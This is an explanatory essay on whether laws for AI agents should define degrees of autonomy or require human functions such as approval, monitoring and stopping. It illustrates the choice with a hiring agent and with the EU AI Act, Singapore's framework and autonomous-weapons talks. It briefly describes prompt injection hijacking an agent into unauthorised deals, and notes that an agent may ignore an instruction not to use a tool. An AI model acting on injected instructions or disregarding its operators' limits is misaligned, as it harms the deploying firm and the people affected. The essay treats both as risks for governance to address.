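# Should rules for AI agents define autonomy or require human functions?

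## What an AI agent is, and two ways to write a rule for one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as using software or sending messages, with limited human direction. Firms already use agents to write code, answer customers and sort job applications, and lawmakers are working out how to govern them. One approach is to define a degree of autonomy or ability and regulate every system that reaches it. Another is to require a person to do certain things whenever somebody uses an agent, such as approving its actions or standing ready to stop it. Some lawyers would do neither because they think existing law already holds people and firms responsible for what their tools do.

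The choice depends on how easily a firm can avoid each kind of law, whether people really do the jobs the law gives them, and how well the wording still fits after a few years of change in the technology. Securities regulators and tax authorities have faced versions of the same problem for decades, so there is more evidence than one might expect for a technology as new as agents.

### What an agent does

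Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications for a job and hands them to a hiring agent, with one recruiter in charge. The recruiter gives the agent the goal of finding the 50 most promising applicants and getting them in for interviews. The agent reads and ranks the applications, then emails 950 rejections and books 50 interviews. Products roughly like this exist. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a recruitment platform from the software company X0PA that keeps human checkpoints at stages such as shortlisting and final selection.

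Such an agent is built around a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. A chatbot on its own produces text and stops. To turn the model into an agent, a developer adds written instructions, usually some memory, and tools, which are pieces of software the model can operate (here, the applicant database, an email account and a calendar). The developer also puts the model in a loop, which *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) describes as reason, act, observe. The model works out a next step and issues a command to a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to work out the following step. If the calendar returns a clash, the agent tries another slot, although nobody wrote an instruction about clashes. The loop runs until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it.

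People want agents because of that freedom to fill in the steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, gives the example of driverless taxis, which could not serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action along the way. The recruiter, like the rider, sets the goal and gives up some control over how it is reached.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven official and policy texts and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. Companies that build agents also define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, under which the models "dynamically direct their own processes". A hiring tool that follows a fixed script from application to rejection letter, with no person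 involved, accomplishes a task independently but does not direct its own process. A law built on OpenAI's wording would cover this tool and one built on Anthropic's arguably would not, although the effect on rejected applicants would be the same.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. Capability is what the system is able to do. Either can be high while the other is low, though people often confuse them. The firm could buy the most capable model on the market and make it ask the recruiter before every action, such as opening a file, scoring an applicant or sending an email. The agent would be just as capable but would have almost no autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It also gives the opposite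 case, a highly autonomous agent that can do very little because its only tool is a calculator. That agent runs through large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching.

Employers often require staff to get approval for tasks they are fully able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), compares AI agents to these employees. Its framework scores what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales, with ability setting the upper limit on permission. The team applied the framework to one of the company's data-engineering agents and set its permission below the level its abilities would have allowed.

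A single agent can have several degrees of autonomy at once. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software firm, sorts the requests that reach its internal IT agent. The agent handles about 60 percent, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, such as updates to the chart of accounts, it proposes a fix that a qualified engineer must approve before it takes effect. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Because the agent's autonomy varies by request, a law that needs one answer per system is hard to apply to it.

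Small differences in wording also change which agents a rule covers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, while Feng and colleagues look at how far a developer designed the agent to operate without its user. If the hiring agent has an approval step that the firm can switch off, it has the capacity to send rejections without approval even when the step is on. A rule for agents "capable of acting without approval" will therefore cover nearly every agent on sale, while a rule for agents "operating without approval" will cover only those whose firms have switched the step off, and the lawmaker will have to find out which firms those are.

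### Trigger and duty

Almost any legal requirement has the form "if these facts hold, somebody must do this". The trigger is the "if" part, which decides whether the law applies. The duty is the other part, what somebody must do once it applies. A law on AI agents needs both. Take the AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill from the US senator Mark Warner, as The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises it. The trigger is a definition: consumer-facing programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously to complete a task, where a simpler program would just answer a prompt. The duty is to operate under user authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable, and to keep records of what the agent did. (The hiring agent would probably fall outside the bill, since its user is a firm.)

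People who argue over defining autonomy or requiring human functions are partly arguing about which half of the rule to specify in more detail, the trigger or the duty. Those who favour definitions concentrate on the trigger. They might use a degree of autonomy or a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability or a proxy for it, such as training compute (the amount of computation used to build the model). The duty that follows could be almost anything, such as a licence, an audit or a ban. Those who favour human functions keep the trigger short and broad and concentrate on the duty. A required human function is a task that the law says a person must perform, such as authorising, reviewing, overriding, stopping or answering for an agent's action. This duty usually falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which is the hiring firm in the example. Duties triggered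 by a capability threshold more often fall on the developer that built the system.

The two camps also tend to worry about different things. A recruiter's signature does little if the danger is what a model can do, and the model's test scores hardly matter if the danger is that a firm hands over decisions about people's livelihoods. Osmond and Jego point out that a huge, advanced language model has no agency when its owner uses it only to generate text, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with permission to change a database has a lot. A high capability threshold would cover the huge model and miss the small one, even though a modest model is enough to send 950 rejections.

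### Rules and standards

In everyday speech, any legal requirement is a rule. Legal theorists use the word more narrowly, for a law that fixes its content in advance. They contrast it with a standard, which leaves the content for someone to judge case by case. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses driving as the example. Under a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, a driver doing 66 has broken the law whatever the circumstances. Under a law against driving faster than is reasonable, a court has to consider the driving conditions to decide. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. Economists have used this distinction to build a theory of when each is worth its cost.

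Korobkin treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum, and laws move along it. If judges keep excusing violations of a speed limit, it starts to work like a standard. Conversely, if one court holds that an unheated flat is not "habitable" and later courts simply follow that precedent, part of the standard has become a rule.

A rule that defines autonomy can be exact or vague, and so can a rule that requires a human function.

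| | Content fixed in advance | Content judged case by case |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition of autonomy** | The law covers any system that sends more than ten messages in a row without a person's approval. | The law covers any system that acts with substantial independence. |
| **Required human function** | A named employee must open each application and record a reason before a rejection goes out. | A competent person must exercise meaningful oversight of rejections. |

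Existing laws are spread across this table. The EU's AI Act, for example, describes AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" without specifying a level. This variety makes evidence from other fields harder to interpret. When an exact definition fails, lawmakers may have been wrong to rely on a definition, or only wrong to make it exact, and the two mistakes have different remedies.

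### Two laws for the hiring agent

Firms can game a trigger or a duty. Definitional evasion means arranging or describing an activity so that it falls outside a trigger without changing its substance, as when the firm merely renames its hiring agent a "ranking assistant". Hollow compliance means performing a duty in form only, as when the recruiter approves all 950 rejections without reading them.

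Careless drafting makes evasion easier. Osmond and Jego warn that reserving the word "agentic" for the top of a five-level scale would exempt systems one level down, even though they already plan and act over many steps. Courts can sometimes counter this with an anti-avoidance doctrine, which lets them look past an arrangement's form to its substance. To detect hollow compliance, IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the agent is performing well, so the rate alone is not reliable evidence.

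Here is a law of each kind for the hiring agent, in one sentence apiece.

- **The autonomy law:** A firm may not use an AI system that rejects job applicants without a person's approval unless an independent auditor has tested the system for bias.
- **The review law:** A firm that uses an AI system in hiring must have a person review each application before the firm rejects the applicant.

The autonomy law leaves open what counts as approval. The firm can add a screen with an "approve all" button, have the recruiter click it once, and argue that the system needs no audit because it no longer rejects anyone without a person's approval. It could also invite the top 50 applicants and never reply to the other 950, instead of sending rejections. If the law does apply and the system passes its audit, the recruiter has nothing left to do, so no one is there to catch the mistake when the agent misreads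 an applicant. But an audit of the whole system can show a pattern of bias that a recruiter reading one file at a time would never see.

The review law does not specify what counts as a review. Reviewing the 950 rejected applications would take the recruiter 47 and a half hours at three minutes each, more than a normal working week, but under 80 minutes at five seconds each. The law's wording does not rule out the faster pace. It also does not specify whether the recruiter sees the agent's score before forming a view, or has the authority to overrule it. The law still depends on a definition, because somebody has to decide whether a spreadsheet filter that drops everyone without a degree is "an AI system". That decision may matter less here, because a careful firm might read applications before rejecting them anyway.

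Both laws single out rejection, which is a defensible place for a safeguard. IMDA makes the same distinction, noting that an agent can easily reschedule a wrongly booked meeting, whereas an email to an outsider is harder to take back. But the ranking comes first and determines nearly everything, and neither law regulates it directly.

The "approve all" button may take the firm outside the autonomy law, while under the review law it becomes the firm's evidence that it complied. Under both laws, the same 950 people get the same email without anyone having read their applications.

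## The case for defining autonomy or capability

Supporters of a definition might compare two versions of the hiring agent, one that waits for the recruiter before each step and one that works through the night and has sent 950 rejections by morning. The overnight version can do far more damage before anybody notices a mistake, so it seems fair to require more of the firm that uses it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that regulators with no way to grade such systems may apply identical standards to all of them, which would create needless barriers for some and leave dangerous gaps in the rules for others.

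Independence also matters legally. Regulators write most of their rules for organisations that act through employees, who can answer for what they do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a system acts without human intervention, the people the rules hold responsible may no longer control the regulated activity. If that is right, regulators need a way to identify when this happens, and a definition of autonomy is an obvious candidate.

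A clear definition also helps firms that buy AI products. A firm choosing between two hiring products wants to know before signing a contract which one will require an audit, and it can find out by checking each product against the definition. If the rule instead imposes a duty of "meaningful oversight", the firm may find out only when a regulator disagrees with its reading of that duty.

A threshold also exempts harmless tools. A duty that applies whenever anybody uses an agent will also cover agents that book meeting rooms, and there are likely to be many more of those than of the worrying kind. Zheng and colleagues expect most real-world agents to operate at the lower three of their five permission levels. This is one cautious company's forecast, but if it is right, a law that starts at level 4 would add no paperwork for most agents.

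### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The framework adopts the newer scale from Feng and colleagues and pairs each higher level with stricter controls.

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. Here are their levels and the controls each must have, applied to the hiring agent.

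| Level and user's role | Control the agent must offer | The hiring agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator** | The user plans the work and invokes or approves each action | The recruiter sorts the applications and asks the agent to summarise one or draft an email |
| **2. Collaborator** | Either side can hand work to the other | The recruiter and the agent split the pile, and the recruiter can change a score or take over |
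| **3. Consultant** | The user can give detailed feedback | The agent ranks everyone after asking what matters for the job, and the recruiter can request changes |
| **4. Approver** | The agent asks for approval of consequential actions | The agent does all the work but stops for a sign-off before it sends rejections |
| **5. Observer** | The user has an emergency off switch | The agent does all the work and sends the rejections, while the recruiter can only read the log or shut it off |

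Feng and colleagues reserve level 5 for agents that give users no means of involvement apart from an off switch. If the agent that rejects 950 people overnight has an approval step that the firm switched off, it is at level 4 as sold but behaves like level 5 in use. Rule-makers who adopt the scale would therefore still have to choose whether to classify agents as sold or as used.

The difference between levels can also be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that earns money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do the same after one click of approval. They also list meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem at level 4. This is a problem for proposals that would impose a heavy legal duty at level 5 and a light one at level 4.

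They propose applying the scale through an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the nonprofit METR, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at, say, level 4 and no higher. The outside body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or better evidence. The certificate would accompany the agent, so the hiring firm could read it before buying and get the kind of advance notice that supporters of definitions want.

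A certificate would cover only a particular set of tools in a particular setting. If the developer added a tool that can edit the applicant database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although the outside body could review minor changes more quickly. A product that changes every few weeks could still need many renewals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, for example, the system does most tasks by itself but relies on a person's input for critical decisions. They do not think full autonomy is a desirable goal unless developers have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and robustly aligned it with human aims.

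They also grade "efficacy", or how much an agent can affect the world, by combining the strength of its effects with the kind of environment it works in. They present this grid as a first heuristic that needs refinement. An agent with limited powers over physical objects gets the same grade as one with intermediate powers that can affect the world only through people. The hiring agent is hard to place. Its emails reach real people directly, so its environment is neither simulated nor mediated, but it does not handle physical objects either. A lawmaker who borrowed the grid would need to add a category for most office software.

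### Using levels to decide who pays

Rules could also use levels of autonomy to assign liability for harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, sets out five levels based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who controls when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. The user is mostly liable at the low levels, but liability shifts towards the developers at the high levels because the user has little control left.

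Interface took the idea from British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the car, the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and places responsibility on a company known as the authorised self-driving entity. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that policymakers define a similar role for robots, so that somebody is answerable when no human is in the loop.

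Interface describes both Acts as using levels of autonomy, but the 2024 Act sets a single threshold. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A regulator must also authorise the vehicle before anyone can rely on the protection, so the owner does not have to judge whether the car meets the threshold. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorisation regime. It also points out that self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads at the time of writing, in April 2025, so there was little evidence of how well the liability rules work.

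One attraction of the scheme is that if level 5 agents carry more liability, developers have a reason to build in approval steps and sell a level 3 or 4 agent instead. But users who expect the developer to pay may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Interface therefore wants both sides to keep some liability, which is sensible but gives up some of the certainty that made levels attractive. The brief is also inconsistent about level 3, where responsibility starts to move towards developers in the summary but still belongs with the user in the main text.

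Another limit is that a rejected applicant in the hiring case could know the agent's exact level and still have trouble recovering any compensation. Interface notes that courts may struggle with harms such as the earnings a person loses by missing out on a job, which lawyers call pure economic loss.

### Measuring autonomy

All of these schemes depend on measuring autonomy, and the methods for doing that are new. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, sets of tasks that researchers score for accuracy. Relying on these benchmarks confuses capability with autonomy.

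Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" instead. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a stand-in user gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

Suppose the pass mark is 90 percent agreement with an expert panel's shortlist, and the hiring agent scores 80 percent alone and 92 percent with a recruiter approving its choices. The test puts it at level 4. But the firm could still run it alone at 80 percent, and 950 people would then get emails from a level 4 agent operating like a level 5 one. The test measures how much help an agent needs, so a bad agent will get a reassuringly low score even if nobody supervises it. That is nearly the opposite of what regulation requires, so the outside body would also need to check how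 the firm has set the agent up.

Autonomy can also be assessed with fewer resources by reading the code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. Without running the applications, three researchers searched the source code for particular settings, such as the one that tells an agent to ask for human input always, only at the end, or never. They scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The paper reports agreement between the raters as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

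| Attribute | What earned the "higher" score | Applications with that score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach both the internet and the host computer | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Its exchanges with other agents have no set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | It never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
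| Observability | It keeps no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, which the team counts as substantial. The raters agreed least about what actions an agent can take, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, and those additions made the code harder to judge.

Scores for human involvement also need care. In two applications, a person was in contact with one sub-agent while the sub-agents doing the work ran without human involvement. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click, and say the answer may depend on what the person is approving. Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when an agent is running, and it requires access that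 a commercial vendor may not want to give.

The pilot is small, but it suggests that a regulator could roughly sort agents without running them. It also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, though Composio consistently overrode the default that runs an agent's code in a sealed-off environment. If developers more widely tend to keep defaults, a rule about the default settings of a few popular toolkits could affect many agents.

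### Capability thresholds

The EU's AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system but does not vary duties according to how autonomous a system is. The definition covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. As Cihon and colleagues note, the Act explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Because any degree of independence is enough, this part of the definition excludes very little.

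The Act sets different duties depending mainly on how a system is used and, for general-purpose models, on capability. Hiring is on its list of high-risk uses, so the hiring agent is not exempt from that category just because a recruiter approves its rejections.

The Act uses training compute to identify the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as one multiplication. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and manage any serious risks it finds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500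 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses 10<sup>26</sup>.

Compute is a stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it tend to do better across a wide range of tasks. It is also much easier to pin down. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and test scores vary with the tasks and the effort that testers put in. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb for the kind of model behind chatbots is

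training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these by six gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's line and below California's and New York's.

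The EU's threshold gives developers about as much advance notice as any law could, but it leaves some room for judgment. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law is meant to address, but the burden is on the developer to make that case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must justify doing so with other evidence, including benchmark results, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

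A compute threshold suits dangers in the model itself, such as an ability to help someone build a weapon. Interface notes that capability measures omit how people interact with a system and how much control they keep. For example, the hiring firm could switch off the approval step without changing the training compute. An exact threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

### Whether autonomy is one quantity

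The main conceptual objection is that autonomy is not a single thing that a law can measure. Osmond and Jego found the same mistakes repeatedly in the eleven texts they surveyed, which include the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales, and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The European Commission's report on agentic AI, for instance, defines the term as a system of several agents, which would exclude a hiring agent that works alone. The New South Wales guidance describes agents as learning continuously, although the model inside a typical deployed agent does not change while it runs.

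They call another of these mistakes the "levels of autonomy" fallacy. On their account, a model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools, which is a difference in kind. How much harm the agent can do then depends on its instructions, its permissions and the code around it. Placing a chatbot and a database-editing agent on the same scale from "human present" to "human absent" gives a regulator little information about what either can access.

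The code-inspection pilot gives some support to this. One application, GPT-Academic, scored "higher" on actions, environment and orchestration, but "lower" on human involvement because it always consults its user. Whether its autonomy is high or low depends on which score one uses, and averaging the scores would not resolve this.

But even if a loop either exists or doesn't, the number of steps between approvals, the range of tools and the length of a run all vary by degree, and a law can grade them. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition of agentic AI also involves a matter of degree, since it includes "minimal human intervention once objectives are set".

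Zheng and colleagues offer a more practical reply. They treat the level as a permission that an organisation grants after assessing the whole system, including the model, the surrounding software and the organisation's own procedures. They define their levels by observable behaviour and decision-making authority, because definitions tied to particular models or benchmarks would soon go out of date. Such a level sums up the permissions that Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine.

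*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which is about regulated industries, uses one scale for where people check the agent's work and another for how far its actions reach. Reversibility belongs on the second scale, since a recruiter's approval does not make a rejection email easier to take back. This seems right, and it means the objection applies to grading with a single number but not to grading as such. But two scales are more complex to apply. Two five-level scales produce 25 combinations, and a firm that wants to know in advance whether the law covers it has to get two assessments right.

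The scales also overlap with the rival approach because they refer to what people do. Feng and colleagues name every level after something a person does. Zheng and colleagues label theirs from "hands on" to "mind off", and the UK's 2024 Act defines autonomous travel partly by whether anyone is monitoring the vehicle. To apply any of these definitions, a regulator has to find out what the people involved actually do, which is also the hard part of enforcing a required human function.

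A firm that takes the recruiter out of the process still breaks the review law, whereas under a law built on Feng and colleagues' levels, it moves from level 4 to level 5 and may continue if it meets that level's duties.

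## The case for specifying what people must do

Supporters of the review law think that if a person ought to consider an application before a firm rejects it, the firm should not be able to drop that person by passing an audit. They would write the requirement directly into the law and leave levels of autonomy to engineers.

A lawmaker can specify what people must do without settling what autonomy is. "A person must approve each rejection" means the same thing whether the hiring agent is at level 4 or level 5. Recruiters and applicants both know what it is to approve a rejection. The lawmaker still has to specify which tools the law covers, but can cover them broadly because a careful firm loses little by being included.

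Requiring a person to perform a task also identifies someone who must answer for it. IMDA describes a supply chain that runs from the model's developer, through the providers of platforms, tools and finished systems, to the deployer and its users, and warns that having so many participants can diffuse accountability. Suppose the hiring agent rejects a qualified nurse because a document-reading tool dropped the second page of her CV. The firm can blame the agent's vendor, who can blame the toolmaker. If the law required a recruiter to approve the rejection, the nurse would at least know whom to ask, and the recruiter would have a reason to open the file. But the recruiter could become a scapegoat for software they had no power to overrule, so the law would also have to require that they have that power.

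Supporters also expect these duties to last. A duty to approve rejections, for example, refers to a recruiter and an applicant, and neither changes when a developer replaces the model. The law on human agents offers some precedent. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out that under German commercial law, even an employee with general authority to act for a business cannot sell the whole enterprise or its land. The commercial code dates from 1897, and its drafters did not need to predict later communications technology to set this limit.

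### Five points at which a person can act

A law can require a person to act before an agent starts, while it runs or after it finishes. The main options are below, along with what each would require the recruiter to do.

| Function | When it happens | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting authority** | Before the agent starts | Decides what it may do alone, such as ranking everyone and booking up to 50 interviews but sending no rejections |
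| **Approving** | Before an action takes effect | Opens each of the 950 proposed rejections and accepts or refuses it |
| **Monitoring** | While the agent runs | Watches for signs of trouble, such as a score of zero for everyone from one university |
| **Overriding or stopping** | When something looks wrong | Changes an applicant's score, or halts the run before more emails go out |
| **Reviewing afterwards** | After the run | Reads a sample of the rejections, corrects mistakes and answers complaints |

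These functions take very different amounts of time. Setting authority might take the recruiter an hour, and the limits still apply overnight when nobody is watching. Approving every rejection takes 47.5 hours at three minutes each, as it would under the review law, but it is the only function that ensures somebody sees every file.

Whether a person can stop an agent depends on how much time they have. If the agent sends one email a second, all 950 rejections go out in under 16 minutes, and a recruiter who comes back from lunch is too late to stop them. A law that relies on a stop button may therefore also need a delay, such as a rule that the agent wait a day before sending rejections.

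Reviewing decisions afterwards takes little time and is quite good at finding a faulty agent. A recruiter can read a random sample of 50 rejections in two and a half hours. If the agent wrongly rejected 48 of the 950 applicants, about one in twenty, a recruiter who recognises mistakes on seeing them has about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. But on average the sample will contain only two or three of the 48, and the rest get no help unless the firm reopens every file.

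### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the company that uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, spot malfunctions and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces.

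Under Article 14, the overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. For the hiring agent, a safe state presumably means that unsent emails stay unsent. These measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore affects how much oversight a system needs under Article 14, but not whether it needs any.

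The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The hiring firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which would rule out a trainee who is not allowed to contradict the software. The firm must monitor the system and suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Employers that use high-risk systems on their own staff must inform the workers and their representatives beforehand.

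None of this requires the recruiter to open an application. Article 14 lists what a person must be able to do, and Article 26 requires the firm to appoint someone who can do it. If a competent recruiter watches the run and could step in, the agent may send all 950 rejections without breaking either article. (EU data protection law separately restricts some decisions made without human involvement.) The review law is much stricter, and so are laws like Colorado's that define what counts as a human review.

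The Act comes closest to the review law in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium used such a system to find banned fans, two people would have to confirm each match before a steward approached anybody. The rule is exact enough for an inspector to check that two people confirmed a match, but it is harder to tell from a log whether the second person examined the face or relied on the first person's answer.

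The two people need not be independent of the search. Both can come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, yet a wrong match can do the most harm in these fields.

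A firm can also end up with both sets of duties. Suppose it buys a general-purpose office agent and uses it to screen job applications. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the firm then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed what the system is for. It would have to meet the design duties in Article 14 for software that somebody else designed. It may lack the information to do so, because its right to help from suppliers does not cover the developer of the underlying model. Hacker and Holweg want lawmakers to extend that right, which seems necessary to give the firm a realistic chance of complying.

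*Article 26* applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028, so firms have some time to prepare.

### Grades of authority and acts an agent may not perform

Hacker and Holweg want human control at two points, rather than a person checking everything an agent does. They think a contract should be valid even if no person reviewed the agent's action, and that it should normally bind whoever deployed the agent.

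One proposal is a statutory list of acts that no agent may perform, or may perform only with extra safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a set value, for example €1 million, which could vary by sector. The proposal responds to concern about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads and so takes control of it. If a hijacked agent agreed to sell the company's factory, the agreement would have no effect, as the buyer would have known from the start.

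A list like this is easy to apply because it depends on the transaction, not the technology. Its weak point is the value threshold, which a firm can avoid by having its agent split a €1.2 million order into two orders of €600,000. The law would therefore need a way to add related orders together.

For everything not on the list, Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" of standard grades of authority. The deployer picks a grade in advance and shows it to outsiders, as a colour for people and a machine-readable certificate for other agents. A deployer's private instructions to its agent would not bind an outsider who had no reason to know about them, but an outsider who ignored a visible signal could not hold the deployer to the deal. For the hiring agent, green might cover booking interviews, amber might cover discussing a salary that the recruiter has to confirm, and signing an employment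 contract would be red.

They illustrate the idea with Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger misleading information about bereavement fares. They argue that a traffic light could have shown that the chatbot had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and that any promise of a discount would then have been void. That is clearer for everybody, but in this case it would also have moved the loss from the airline to the passenger. A grade of authority protects outsiders only if they notice and understand it, and a bereaved person booking a flight may not.

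The scheme also does little for the 950 rejected applicants. A rejection email is not a contract whose validity is in question, so no colour would stop it. A lawmaker who wanted to protect the applicants could still adopt the list and add "rejecting a job applicant" to it.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore has gone furthest in setting out what people should do around agents day to day. Its government launched IMDA's framework at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

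IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale, so it puts much of the human work before the agent starts. The organisation decides which tools and data the agent can reach, how closely it must follow a set procedure, and how to take it offline if it malfunctions. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a recruiter who cannot see salary records could not let the hiring agent see them. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by software to limits written into the agent's instructions, since an agent may ignore an instruction not to use a tool but cannot use a tool it has no access to.

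Once the agent is running, a person approves only certain actions. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users can add their own, such as approval for any purchase above a chosen amount. The 950 rejections would count as irreversible. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

The form of the approval matters too. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear and to state the risk, and suggests that people could be required to write down a reason before deciding on high-risk actions. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, for example, reads files without asking but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lapses at the end of the session. When it proposes a complicated command, it explains the command in plain language, including any side effects.

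These aims can conflict in the hiring case. A screen with 950 names and one button is short and clear, but requiring a written reason for each rejection is probably the better safeguard. Writing 950 reasons is tedious enough that the recruiter may ask for fewer rejections at a time, though the recruiter could also paste the same reason for every candidate.

IMDA also expects organisations to check that their oversight works. Dayos, the firm whose agent resets passwords without an engineer, has a reviewer audit a selection of those automatic decisions every two weeks. The company can still correct mistakes then because every action in the category is reversible. Reviewing decisions afterwards is sensible for password resets but poorly suited to rejections. The framework's case studies describe what firms do but contain little evidence on how often their reviewers catch mistakes.

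### Defining autonomous weapons or requiring human control

Diplomats have argued over this choice for more than a decade. Member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017.

Much of the early argument was about definitions. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent. China's 2018 working paper listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons, including that nobody could stop the weapon after launch and that it could expand its own abilities through experience. Hardly any existing weapons met either description. A ban based on these definitions would have required the countries that supported it to give up almost nothing, and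 weapons that choose their own targets but can be switched off would have stayed legal.

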